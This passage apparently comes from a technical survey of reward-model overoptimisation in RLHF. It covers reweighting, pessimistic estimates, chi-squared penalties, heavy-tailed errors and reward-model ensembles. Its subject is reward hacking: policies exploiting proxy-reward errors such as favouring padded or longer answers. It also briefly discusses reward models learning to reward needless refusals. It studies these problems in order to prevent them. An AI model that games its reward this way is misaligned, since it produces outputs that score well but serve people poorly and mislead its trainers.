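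Here $W$ is the largest possible weight, $C$ is the largest possible loss on one pair, and $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how easily the reward model can fit random labels. The bound shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, but $W$ can be very large. With 33,000 pairs, $C=1$ and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.015 if every weight is 1. A pair of long answers in the running example would have a weight of 20 million, which makes the term about 300,000. Guessing has a loss of 0.69, so a bound this large is uninformative.

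Ackermann and colleagues used the weights unaltered in their example of a policy that picks points in a square. Reweighting restored the reward model's accuracy near the current policy, and the policy came close to the best possible reward in three stages, while ordinary training stalled.

They then trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled 278,496 pairs and judged how often the trained policy's summaries beat the reference summaries. "Standard RL" in the table is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, except for the largest model, where it is GRPO, a related method.

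| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.7% | 76.1% | 64.8% | 70.3% |
| Weighted Preference Optimization | 47.0% | 77.1% | 64.5% | 71.5% |
| Standard RL | 62.9% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 64.9% |
| OCRM, three stages | 73.6% | 89.6% | 75.4% | 79.8% |

The figures for Pythia 1B average three runs, and the others come from single runs. The improvement over standard RL was smaller on a chatbot task, at about three points for each of two models. The improvement did not depend on the gold model, since the summarisation win rate still rose from 57.0% to 70.4% with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge. The extra computation added 19% to the running time.

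### How much the weights contribute

The weights in these language-model experiments were very different from the ones in the derivation. To limit the noise, Ackermann and colleagues replaced $w$ with

$$\left(\frac{w}{0.9 + 0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}.$$

The exponent alone would reduce a ratio of $e^{100}$ to a weight of 1.1. The denominator also caps the ratio at 10, so no weight can exceed 1.002. A pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely still gets a weight of 0.90. If the weights were spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, the effective sample size would be 99.9% of the actual sample size. These weights add almost no noise because they barely change the fit.

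Ackermann and colleagues justify the exponent by saying that it roughly averages the probability ratio over the tokens of a 106-token chatbot answer. But that average would need an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009, which is nine times the one they use.

Other parts of OCRM could explain its success. In a test with one run per variant, the researchers changed them separately:

| Pythia 1B summarisation | Win rate |
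|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 59.6% |
| Optimiser and value network reset | 60.0% |
| KL reference moved, original reward model kept | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference gave 7.9 of the 9.0 points that two-stage OCRM gained over PPO. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between runs, since the three runs of two-stage OCRM in the main experiment had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Three-stage OCRM scored 4.2 points higher than moving the reference, which is more suggestive but still compares single runs.

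Those 4.2 points also cannot be attributed to the weights, because the reward model was never retrained with equal weights for comparison. A retrained model might overrate slightly different responses, and that alone could stop the policy from exploiting the first model's mistakes.

Varying the exponent tests more directly whether the weights cause the improvement. With exponents from 0.001 to 0.03, two-stage OCRM won between 70.0% and 74.4% of comparisons, against 64.4% for PPO, and the win rate showed no consistent trend. At 0.03, a pair that had become $e^{100}$ times less likely would get a weight of 0.05, so the weights would change the fit considerably. If they were the main source of the improvement, a thirtyfold change in the exponent should have had a clearer effect.

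Retraining more often made the results worse, though it too should have helped, because the weights would match the policy more closely. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this happened because the newly reset value network was inaccurate early in each stage. The experiments show that OCRM as a whole clearly beat standard training, but they provide little evidence that importance weighting was the reason.

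### Weighting by the current policy alone

OCRM requires the probability of each labelled response under the policy that wrote it. Developers who use public datasets pooled from many models often don't have these probabilities. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024, doesn't need them because it multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by the current policy's probabilities for the two responses, without dividing by the original policy's probabilities.

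WPO's weights are meant to make the data match the current policy's responses, but they do so only if the original policy was equally likely to write every response. Suppose the original policy wrote answer A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the current policy writes each half the time. Importance weighting gives A a weight of 0.56 (0.5/0.9) and B a weight of 5 (0.5/0.1), so each makes up half of the weighted data. WPO gives both a weight of 0.5, so A still makes up 90%.

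Ackermann and colleagues tested a version of WPO that adjusts for response length. It did better than DPO on three of the four summarisation models, by 1.0 to 3.3 points, but slightly worse on the fourth and worse on both chatbot models. Ackermann and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but these results are mixed.

### Adapting to unlabelled responses

Responses from the current policy are easier to generate than to have people label. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses unlabelled responses to change how the reward model represents text. Its method, DIAL, adds a second output, called a critic, to the reward model. The critic learns to tell the internal representations of labelled responses from those of unlabelled ones, while the language model learns to make them indistinguishable and to rank the labelled pairs correctly.

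The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Unlike a probability ratio, this distance is still meaningful when the two distributions do not overlap. Wu and Choudhury show that the error on the unlabelled set is at most the error on the labelled set plus a multiple of this distance.

Most of the tests of DIAL examine how well preferences transfer from one kind of text to another. DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when the labels were in English and the test answers were in Korean, Thai or Chinese. With ten labelled examples of safe and unsafe answers and 130,000 unlabelled ones, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. Transfer from short fragments of argument to full student essays was much harder. The correlation with human scores rose from 0.52 to 0.58, while a model trained on labelled essays reached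 0.86.

They also adapted the reward model to the policy's latest responses after each round of PPO. The prompts were questions that might be harmful, and the true reward measured whether the policy correctly chose to answer or refuse. Over three runs, the policy improved faster than one trained against a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. This experiment is closer to the problem of overoptimisation than the transfer tests are, but choosing whether to answer or refuse is much simpler than judging open-ended text.

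Matching the representations of labelled and unlabelled data can also align examples that should be kept apart. In an example from Wu and Choudhury, a model learns from labels to pick the vegetable out of a group of fruit, while the unlabelled task is to pick the fruit out of a group of vegetables. The model could succeed on the labels and align the two sets while learning only to prefer whatever isn't fruit. Similarly, a reward model could represent a policy's padded answers as if they were good long answers from the labelled data, and there would be no labels on the padded answers to correct the mistake.

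### Learning the weights from a trusted set

Two methods from 2026 choose weights by their effect on the finished reward model. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, start with a small set of trusted labels from the target domain. They briefly train a reward model on a large, mixed dataset, calculate how a small change in each training pair's weight would have changed the loss on the trusted set, and adjust the weights. They repeat this over several training runs.

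In one experiment, the large dataset held 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The trusted set held 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and coding, labelled by experts or by checking the answers. Learned weights reduced the loss on separate test pairs from 0.663, barely better than guessing, to 0.557. Driss and colleagues also tried methods that discard the training pairs judged least useful, but even the best did worse than the learned weights. When these methods kept only a small share of the data, the chosen answers tended to be longer, which could have taught the reward model to rely on length.

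Trusted labels can be used to set the weights or added directly to the training data. Driss and colleagues compared the two uses at several label budgets and got the best results by using 250 trusted pairs to set the weights and training on the rest. Using a small target set for weighting therefore gave a benefit that training on the same labels did not.

Learned weights can reduce the influence of bad verdicts as well as irrelevant ones, whereas importance weights cannot, because they depend only on the responses. When Driss and colleagues added comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, the learned weights undid the damage in almost all cases. A developer applying the method to overoptimisation would need fewer new labels, but would still have to collect some trusted ones on the policy's own responses.

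Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, aimed to change a bias instead of targeting a particular set of responses. They used RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect answers in different styles. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the incorrect one in its easy comparisons, and shorter or more lightly formatted in its hard ones. They tried to raise the loss on the easy comparisons and lower it on the hard ones, so that the reward model would rely less on style.

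To find weights for the training pairs, they sampled many parameter settings close to those of a trained reward model. If the loss on a training pair and the loss on the hard comparisons tend to rise and fall together across these settings, giving that pair more weight should lower the loss on the hard comparisons. They call the estimated effect of this reweighting a susceptibility. They used the susceptibilities for all 74,508 training pairs to calculate the smallest change in weights that should produce the target, then scaled up that change and retrained the model.

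| Accuracy, average of five runs | Original weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The new weights greatly reduced the model's preference for style but did not make it better at recognising correct answers overall. The gain on hard comparisons is not independent evidence, because Wang and colleagues used the same benchmark to set the weights. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for these they reversed the annotators' verdicts, so the method changed some labels as well as how much each one counted.

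The method also lowered accuracy on the easy comparisons from 96.3% to 52.2% for prompts about safety that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a much shorter refusal. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 because they favour long answers, but they also teach the reward model not to reward needless refusals. Restoring their weights to 1 recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy and kept the improvement on hard comparisons.

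Neither of these 2026 studies trained a policy against its reweighted reward model. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiments, penalising length made the policy more confident and less accurate, so a reward model that relies less on style could still lead a policy to exploit something else.

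## Penalties for leaving the labelled region

Reweighting cannot make up for missing labels. Another option is to leave the labels as they are and discourage the policy from producing responses whose rewards are uncertain given those labels. Statisticians call this pessimism, because it lowers a response's estimated reward in proportion to the uncertainty of the estimate.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that overoptimisation happens mostly because the usual methods make poor use of the labels, rather than because the labels hold too little information for any method to succeed. A fixed set of labels can be enough to learn a policy about as good as the best policy the labels cover well, but ordinary optimisation may not find it.

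### Coverage coefficients

The coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ measures how well responses from the reference policy represent its own:

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts. It equals 1 for the reference policy and is larger for any other. It is also the factor by which importance weighting shrinks the effective sample size, if the weights apply to single responses. For independently sampled pairs the factor is $C^{\pi}$ squared.

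Suppose the reference policy gives a plain answer 90% of the time, a list 9.99% of the time, and a 2,000-word essay 0.01% of the time. The coefficient is 1.1 for a policy that always gives the plain answer, 10 for one that always gives the list, and 10,000 for one that always gives the essay.

The coefficient limits how far the reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. If $\hat r$ is the estimated reward and $r$ the true one, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

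$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big|\hat r - r\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{C^{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r - r)^2\big]}.$$

If the typical error on the reference policy's responses is 0.2 points, the average error is at most 0.6 points for the policy that always gives the list. The limit for the policy that always gives the essay is 20 points, which is too high to be useful.

If the list is the best response, a developer would like the number of labels needed to depend on the list's coefficient of 10. Huang and colleagues call such a guarantee single-policy concentrability. A method that only maximises the estimated reward needs coverage of every policy it might choose, with coefficients here as high as 10,000, because it will pick the essay if the essay is overrated.

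Pessimism removes that requirement. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward, and let $\hat J(\pi)$ be an estimate lowered by a margin $b(\pi)$ that is at least as large as the estimation error. Then $\hat J(\pi)$ never exceeds $J(\pi)$. If $\hat\pi$ has the highest lowered estimate, then for any other policy $\pi^*$,

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi^*) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) - 2\,b(\pi^*).$$

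The final bound includes only the margin of $\pi^*$. Estimates for other policies may have huge errors, but lowering the estimates prevents those errors from making the policies look attractive. Setting $\pi^*$ to the reference policy also shows that the selected policy cannot be much worse than the reference, provided the reference policy's margin is small.

The coefficient assumes that annotators compared pairs drawn at random from the reference policy. In the earlier example where nobody compared prose with lists, a policy that writes only lists has a coefficient of just 2, even though the labels provide no evidence about whether lists are better than prose. A measure based on the labelled comparisons would detect this gap.

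### A pessimistic estimate in numbers

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, provide such a measure for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. Let $\phi(y)$ be the features of a response, $\hat w$ the fitted weights and $v$ the features of a baseline. For a single response, their lower estimate is

$$\hat r_{\text{low}}(y) = \hat w^{\top}(\phi(y)-v) \;-\; f\,\sqrt{(\phi(y)-v)^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\phi(y)-v)}.$$

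Here $\Sigma$ is the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$ over the labelled pairs, and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the inverse defined. The factor $f$ sets the level of confidence and, for small $\lambda$, shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of labels $n$ grows. The square root is large when few labelled pairs differ in the way the response differs from the baseline.

They show why this matters with an example of four abstract responses. One can read the responses' features as padding, which lowers true reward by 1 point, and citing a source, which raises it by 0.1. All but one of the $n$ comparisons are between the two padded answers. The other compares the two answers without a source, one padded and one plain. The plain answer is better, but the annotator prefers the padded one with probability 27%.

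If that happens, the only label about padding favours it, so maximum likelihood gives padding as much weight as the model allows. More comparisons between the two padded answers cannot correct this. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss from choosing the response with the highest fitted reward stays above 0.1 however large $n$ becomes, while the pessimistic method's loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

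The table below shows the results for 1,000 comparisons of the padded answers, with the limit on the size of the weights. We assume that the 1,000 labels estimate the value of a source correctly, use the plain answer as the baseline, and subtract one standard error.

| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Standard error | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded, with source | −0.9 | 1.46 | 2.00 | −0.54 |
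| Padded, no source | −1.0 | 1.36 | 2.00 | −0.64 |
| Plain, no source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, with source | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Maximum likelihood picks the second-worst response, while the lower estimate picks the best. Annotators never labelled the best response, but the data cover it well because it differs from the plain answer only in having a source, and 1,000 comparisons bear on that difference. The labelled region therefore depends on which differences annotators have judged, and a response can lie inside it without appearing in the data.

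A poor choice of baseline can cancel these benefits. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest taking $v$ from the most common response in the data, which here is the padded answer without a source. Relative to that baseline, adding a source is a safe improvement worth 0.04 after the penalty, while the effect of removing the padding is highly uncertain. The method then chooses the padded answer with a source, even if the annotator had correctly preferred the plain one. Their theorem still holds, but the data cover the best response so poorly relative to the baseline that the theorem gives almost no guarantee. Pessimism keeps a policy close to its baseline, so the baseline itself has to be acceptable.

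The lower estimate also depends on having the right features. In the earlier example of a reward model linear in length, subtracting two standard errors after 100,000 labels still leaves an 800-word answer with a predicted gain of 5.86 points, although the true gain is zero. This kind of pessimism corrects for variance but not for extrapolation bias. For rewards that are not linear in their parameters, Zhu and colleagues' bound includes an error that more labels do not remove. They acknowledge that developers may not be able to apply the formula directly to a neural network, and suggest penalties for leaving the original policy as a substitute.

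### Why direct methods need broader coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) compares DPO with two-stage RLHF, which also samples responses from the policy during training and applies the KL penalty to them.

They prove that DPO needs global coverage, a limit $C_{\text{glo}}$ on the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for every policy and every response. This holds only if the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$, which is unrealistic for long texts. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 10%, has probability $10^{-100}$, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ would have to be at least $10^{100}$.

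Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy only ever produces the first two. DPO's implicit reward for each of those is slightly too low by the same amount, $e$. The difference between them is exactly right, so no preference label contradicts the fit. But an implicit reward is a statement about probability, and lowering both leaves a share of

$$1 - e^{-e/\beta}$$

for the third response (in the exponent, $e$ is the error and the base is the usual constant). If the error is 0.05 points, the share is 5% at $\beta=1$ and 39% at $\beta=0.1$. The policy then often writes something that the reference policy never does, and its KL divergence is infinite. Rafailov and colleagues described a similar gap in DPO's loss. Song and colleagues show that the gap remains even when DPO's implicit rewards are almost perfect on everything the reference policy produces.

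Two-stage RLHF avoids this failure if the reward model's scores are bounded. If every score lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, the KL-penalised policy's divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R'/\beta$, so the labels only have to cover policies within that limit. This condition is weaker but can still be demanding. With scores between $-5$ and $5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 100 nats.

Song and colleagues used this analysis to design HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty calculated on fresh samples from the policy. The samples need no labels. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, and averaged three runs:

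| Model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO divergence (nats) | HyPO divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

On a chat benchmark, DPO lowered the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. Since both methods use the same preference labels, some of the drop under DPO came from how it used those labels rather than from which labels were missing. HyPO still did worse than published results for PPO on the summarisation task.

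### What the KL penalty measures

Developers use the KL penalty because, according to a survey by Liu and colleagues, it helps stabilise training when the reward model is noisy or misspecified. However, it is an imperfect substitute for penalising distance from the labelled data.

A KL penalty measures a policy's distance from the reference policy, which may produce responses unlike those that were labelled. Suppose a developer uses a public dataset whose responses never contain tables, while the reference policy puts a table in 30% of its answers. Raising that share to 90% increases the KL divergence by only 0.8 nats, although no annotator has judged a table. Moving towards a style that is common in the dataset but rare in the reference policy could incur a much larger penalty.

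The second is that KL divergence is an average of logarithms. If the policy produces some response a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, and the reference policy does so with a much smaller probability $q$, that response adds roughly

$$\alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{q}$$

to the divergence. Making $q$ a thousand times smaller adds only $6.9\,\alpha$. Song and colleagues point out that the ratio of probabilities can therefore be exponentially large even when the divergence is modest. At 2 nats, a response that the policy writes 10% of the time can be about 485 million times more likely than it was under the reference policy. So although missing labels are a weak explanation for failures in half of a policy's responses at that divergence, they could easily explain failures in a tenth of them.

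Two policies with similar divergences can also differ greatly in coverage. In the example where the optimised policy writes a 2,000-word answer 45% of the time, the divergence is 3.4 nats and the coverage coefficient is about 2,000. A policy that samples evenly from a fixed 1/31 of the reference policy's output has the same divergence but a coefficient of 31.

Best-of-n is safer in this respect. It cannot make any response more than $n$ times as likely as before, and integrating the square of the density $nu^{n-1}$ gives a coverage coefficient of

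$$C^{\text{bon}} = \frac{n^2}{2n-1},$$

or roughly $n/2$, if no response repeats. Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of 5.9 nats but a coefficient of only 500, a quarter of that of the policy at 3.4 nats. This does not prevent overoptimisation. The bound on the average error still grows like $\sqrt{n/2}$, so large $n$ allows large errors, but the growth is gradual and a developer can calculate it in advance.

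A penalty on overall distance limits how far the policy moves but does not steer it away from the responses whose scores are least reliable. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acted like stopping training earlier.

### When errors have heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study an extreme case of the average's weakness. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. How much proxy reward a policy can gain at a given KL divergence then depends on the tail of the error distribution under the reference policy. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

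Their proof constructs a policy directly. Choose a large threshold $t$, and raise the chance that the error exceeds it to $c/t$, leaving relative probabilities on each side unchanged. Errors above $t$ then contribute at least $c$ to the average, whatever $t$ is. If $\bar F(t)$ is the original chance of exceeding $t$, the divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ rises. With an exponential tail, the divergence settles near $c$, and with a normal tail it grows.

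For example, let the chance of an error above $t$ be $t^{-3}$, and take $c = 10$. All three policies below gain about 10 points of proxy reward or more:

| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above it | KL divergence (nats) | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The KL divergence falls towards zero as the coverage coefficient grows very large. By comparison, if the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.15 nats could raise their average by at most 0.55 points.

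True reward hardly changes in the last row because the policy behaves like the reference policy in 99,999 responses out of 100,000. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which proxy reward grows without limit while true reward, if it is light-tailed, ends up no better than before training. They prove that such policies exist but not that training finds them. They think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow under an ordinary penalty, in which case true reward could still rise. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit.

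They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. Scores for random strings of tokens also looked roughly normal with the smaller reward model, but were ambiguous with the larger one. A search for strings with extreme scores found one that scored only 1.9 points above the average. The string was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.02 points.

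So heavy tails probably did not cause overoptimisation in reward models like these, though the tests measured the tail of the score rather than of the error, and the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible strings. Since Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall anyway, Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and true reward are not independent, and that responses with high errors tend to be bad. A reward model that had learned a shortcut, such as favouring longer responses, would produce this pattern.

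A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward. The cap is harmless when extreme scores are mistakes, but it distorts the goal when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would ignore very large gains and losses.

Kwa and colleagues also cite Laidlaw and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty on individual actions can be ineffective and proposed comparing how often two policies reach each state instead. In a task with many steps, a few small changes of action can lead to entirely new states. But comparing states instead of actions does not solve the problem of heavy tails if the penalty is still a KL divergence.

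### The chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence. In its usual form it is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\big(\pi(y\mid x)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = C^{\pi}-1.$$

Expanding the square gives the second equality, so penalising chi-squared divergence is the same as penalising the coverage coefficient.

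This is why it can do what the KL penalty cannot. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz bound, a policy's estimated reward is too high by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi}}$. The product of two positive numbers is never more than half the sum of their squares, so for any $\beta>0$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,C^{\pi} \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

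The last term does not depend on the policy, so a developer who maximises estimated reward minus a chi-squared penalty is maximising a lower bound on true reward. This is a form of pessimism that needs no explicit estimate of uncertainty. The bound requires only that the squared error has a finite average. No such bound holds for KL divergence in general, as the heavy-tailed example shows.

The two penalties also produce differently shaped policies. With the penalty $\frac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$, the solution is

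$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \max\left\{0,\; 1+\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Probability now rises in a straight line with reward instead of exponentially. In the toy example with $\beta=1$, the KL-penalised policy writes the 2,000-word answer 45% of the time and the chi-squared policy 0.1% of the time. The two values of $\beta$ are not strictly comparable, but the chi-squared policy would reach 45% only if $\beta$ fell to 0.002.

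Huang and colleagues turn this into a version of DPO, called χPO, which needs no separate reward model. A pure chi-squared penalty can drive a probability to zero, at which point the probability no longer reveals the reward. They therefore use the two penalties together. Writing $z=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ and setting the derivative of the combined objective to zero gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,(z + \log z) + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

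DPO has only $\beta\log z$, so adding $z$ takes one line of code. The extra term greatly reduces how much a response's probability must rise to represent a large reward. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO has to make a response 485 million times more likely to represent it as 2 points better than one whose probability has not changed. With the extra $z$, the response only has to become 18 times more likely.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO achieves single-policy concentrability. Adding an ordinary imitation term to DPO's objective achieves this only under a convexity condition that language models fail to meet. The guarantee for χPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model. They also show that if people's preferences can be circular, so that no single reward explains them, no method can match the best well-covered policy given coverage of that policy alone.

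Like the KL penalty, the chi-squared penalty measures distance from the reference policy, so it helps only if the labels cover the responses that policy tends to produce. It also cannot reduce $\varepsilon$. If a reward model overrates jargon in ordinary responses, the penalty limits how much a policy can gain from that error but does not correct it.

### Ensembles of reward models

Measuring uncertainty for each response would avoid relying on the reference policy at all. The most common approach is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. In an early and influential test, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ of an ensemble. One is the plain mean, $\bar R$. The others are

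$$R_{\min} = \min_i R_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{var}} = \bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2.$$

Three invented responses show the difference, with five reward models and $\lambda=0.5$:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean less variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and good | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Overrated by some models | 6.0, 1.0, 0.5, 5.0, 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
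| Overrated by all models | 5.0, 5.1, 4.9, 5.0, 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

Of the first two responses, the overrated one has the higher mean score, but the good one ranks higher under both conservative rules. None of the three rules rejects the third response, because the models give it similar scores.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and the proxies were much smaller, mostly 44 million parameters. Some experiments flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Combining the ensemble's scores by taking the minimum or applying a variance penalty showed no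 overoptimisation, while taking the plain mean still led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. With PPO and no KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent it, which lowered the final gold score considerably. The two penalties evidently guard against partly different errors, so a small amount of each worked better than a large amount of one.

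All five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same labels. Only the random seed varied, which changed the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. Coste and colleagues gave every member the full dataset because training on less of it makes each one less accurate. As a result, disagreement among the members does not reflect how a different sample of labels would have changed their predictions.

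In the example with padded answers, five linear reward models would all fit the same mistaken label and value padding at exactly 1.36 points, so neither conservative rule would lower that score. Large networks do differ from seed to seed, and the bigger gains with noisy labels suggest that the ensemble members made different errors in fitting the noise. But if annotators preferred longer answers in the shared data, every member would tend to learn that preference.

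Models in an ensemble can agree closely and still be wrong, because their disagreement reflects only the errors they don't share. Suppose each model's error on some kind of response is the sum of a shared part with a standard deviation of 1 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.5. Using the minimum of five scores instead of their mean lowers the estimate by 0.6 points on average, but the error in the mean has a standard deviation of 1.02. Even with a thousand models, it would be 1.00. Training the models on different labels, or from different pretrained models, should help by turning shared errors into individual ones, though errors that all annotators share would remain.

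The gold-model design also makes ensembles look slightly better than they would with human labels. It flips labels at random, so the errors don't bias all the ensemble members in the same direction, as human mistakes often do.

### What pessimism gives up

A penalty on uncertainty lowers the estimates of good and bad responses alike. Suppose that, after a Bayesian adjustment, a novel response has an expected true reward of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.9, and a familiar one has 0.6 with a standard error of 0.2. The novel response has about a two-in-three chance of being better. Subtracting one standard error reduces its score to 0.1 and the familiar response's to 0.4, so a pessimistic policy chooses the familiar response and loses an average of 0.4 points of true reward.

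Shrinkage, which multiplied each score by its reliability in the example of 1,000 candidates, would select the novel response. It is designed to maximise the average true reward, and it is the better rule if its assumptions about the spread of true rewards are right. Pessimism lowers the average but gives protection when those assumptions are wrong or when a single bad response would do serious harm.

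The loss from a penalty is largest where a reward model would have generalised correctly. Song and colleagues analyse a case in which the best response is missing from the labelled pairs. With suitable features, DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair and raise that of the missing one, because the features let it infer what would be better still. Without such features, it may raise the probability of a bad response instead. A strong penalty prevents either change, and a developer cannot tell from the labels on those pairs which one it has prevented.

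The loss can also become permanent through the hot stove effect, because annotators who judge a pessimistic policy's output will rarely see the penalised responses. Zhu and colleagues note that the same uncertainty term can instead be used to seek out the pairs whose differences past comparisons cover least.

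## Choosing which new comparisons to label

A pessimistic policy avoids kinds of responses that the existing labels don't cover well, but only new labels can show how people would judge them. A labelling budget covers a tiny fraction of the possible comparisons, so developers have to choose the prompts, the responses to each prompt, and the pairs that people will judge. These choices depend on one another. Even with a very good rule for pairing responses, developers can't find a problem with 2,000-word answers if nobody has sampled any.

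### Rules for choosing a pair

Many selection rules use two numbers for each candidate pair. In the linear Bradley-Terry model, these are the estimated reward gap $\hat g$ and its standard error $s$:

$$\hat g = \hat w^{\top}\Delta\phi, \qquad s = \sqrt{\Delta\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\Delta\phi}.$$

Here $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two responses' features, $\hat w$ are the fitted weights, and $\Lambda$ is the Fisher information from the labels so far.

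Random sampling uses neither number and gives every pair in the pool the same chance of being labelled, so anything rare in the pool gets few labels.

Uncertainty sampling picks the pair with the smallest $|\hat g|$, where the predicted probability that either response wins is closest to 50%. It skips pairs on which the model is confident, even if the model is wrong about them.

Another rule picks the pair with the largest $s$. This is a step-by-step version of G-optimal design, which makes the least precise prediction as precise as possible. The rule uses labels on unusual pairs even when the winner is obvious, and leaves few for ordinary pairs where the choice is close.

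D-optimal design shrinks the overall uncertainty about the weights by making the determinant of $\Lambda$ as large as possible. If $p$ is the predicted chance that the first response wins, then adding a pair changes the determinant to

$$\det\big(\Lambda + p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}\big) = \det(\Lambda)\,\big(1 + p(1-p)\,s^2\big).$$

The rule therefore favours pairs with a large $s$ and a $p$ near one half. It undervalues regions where the model is confidently wrong, and it can't select for differences that the features don't capture.

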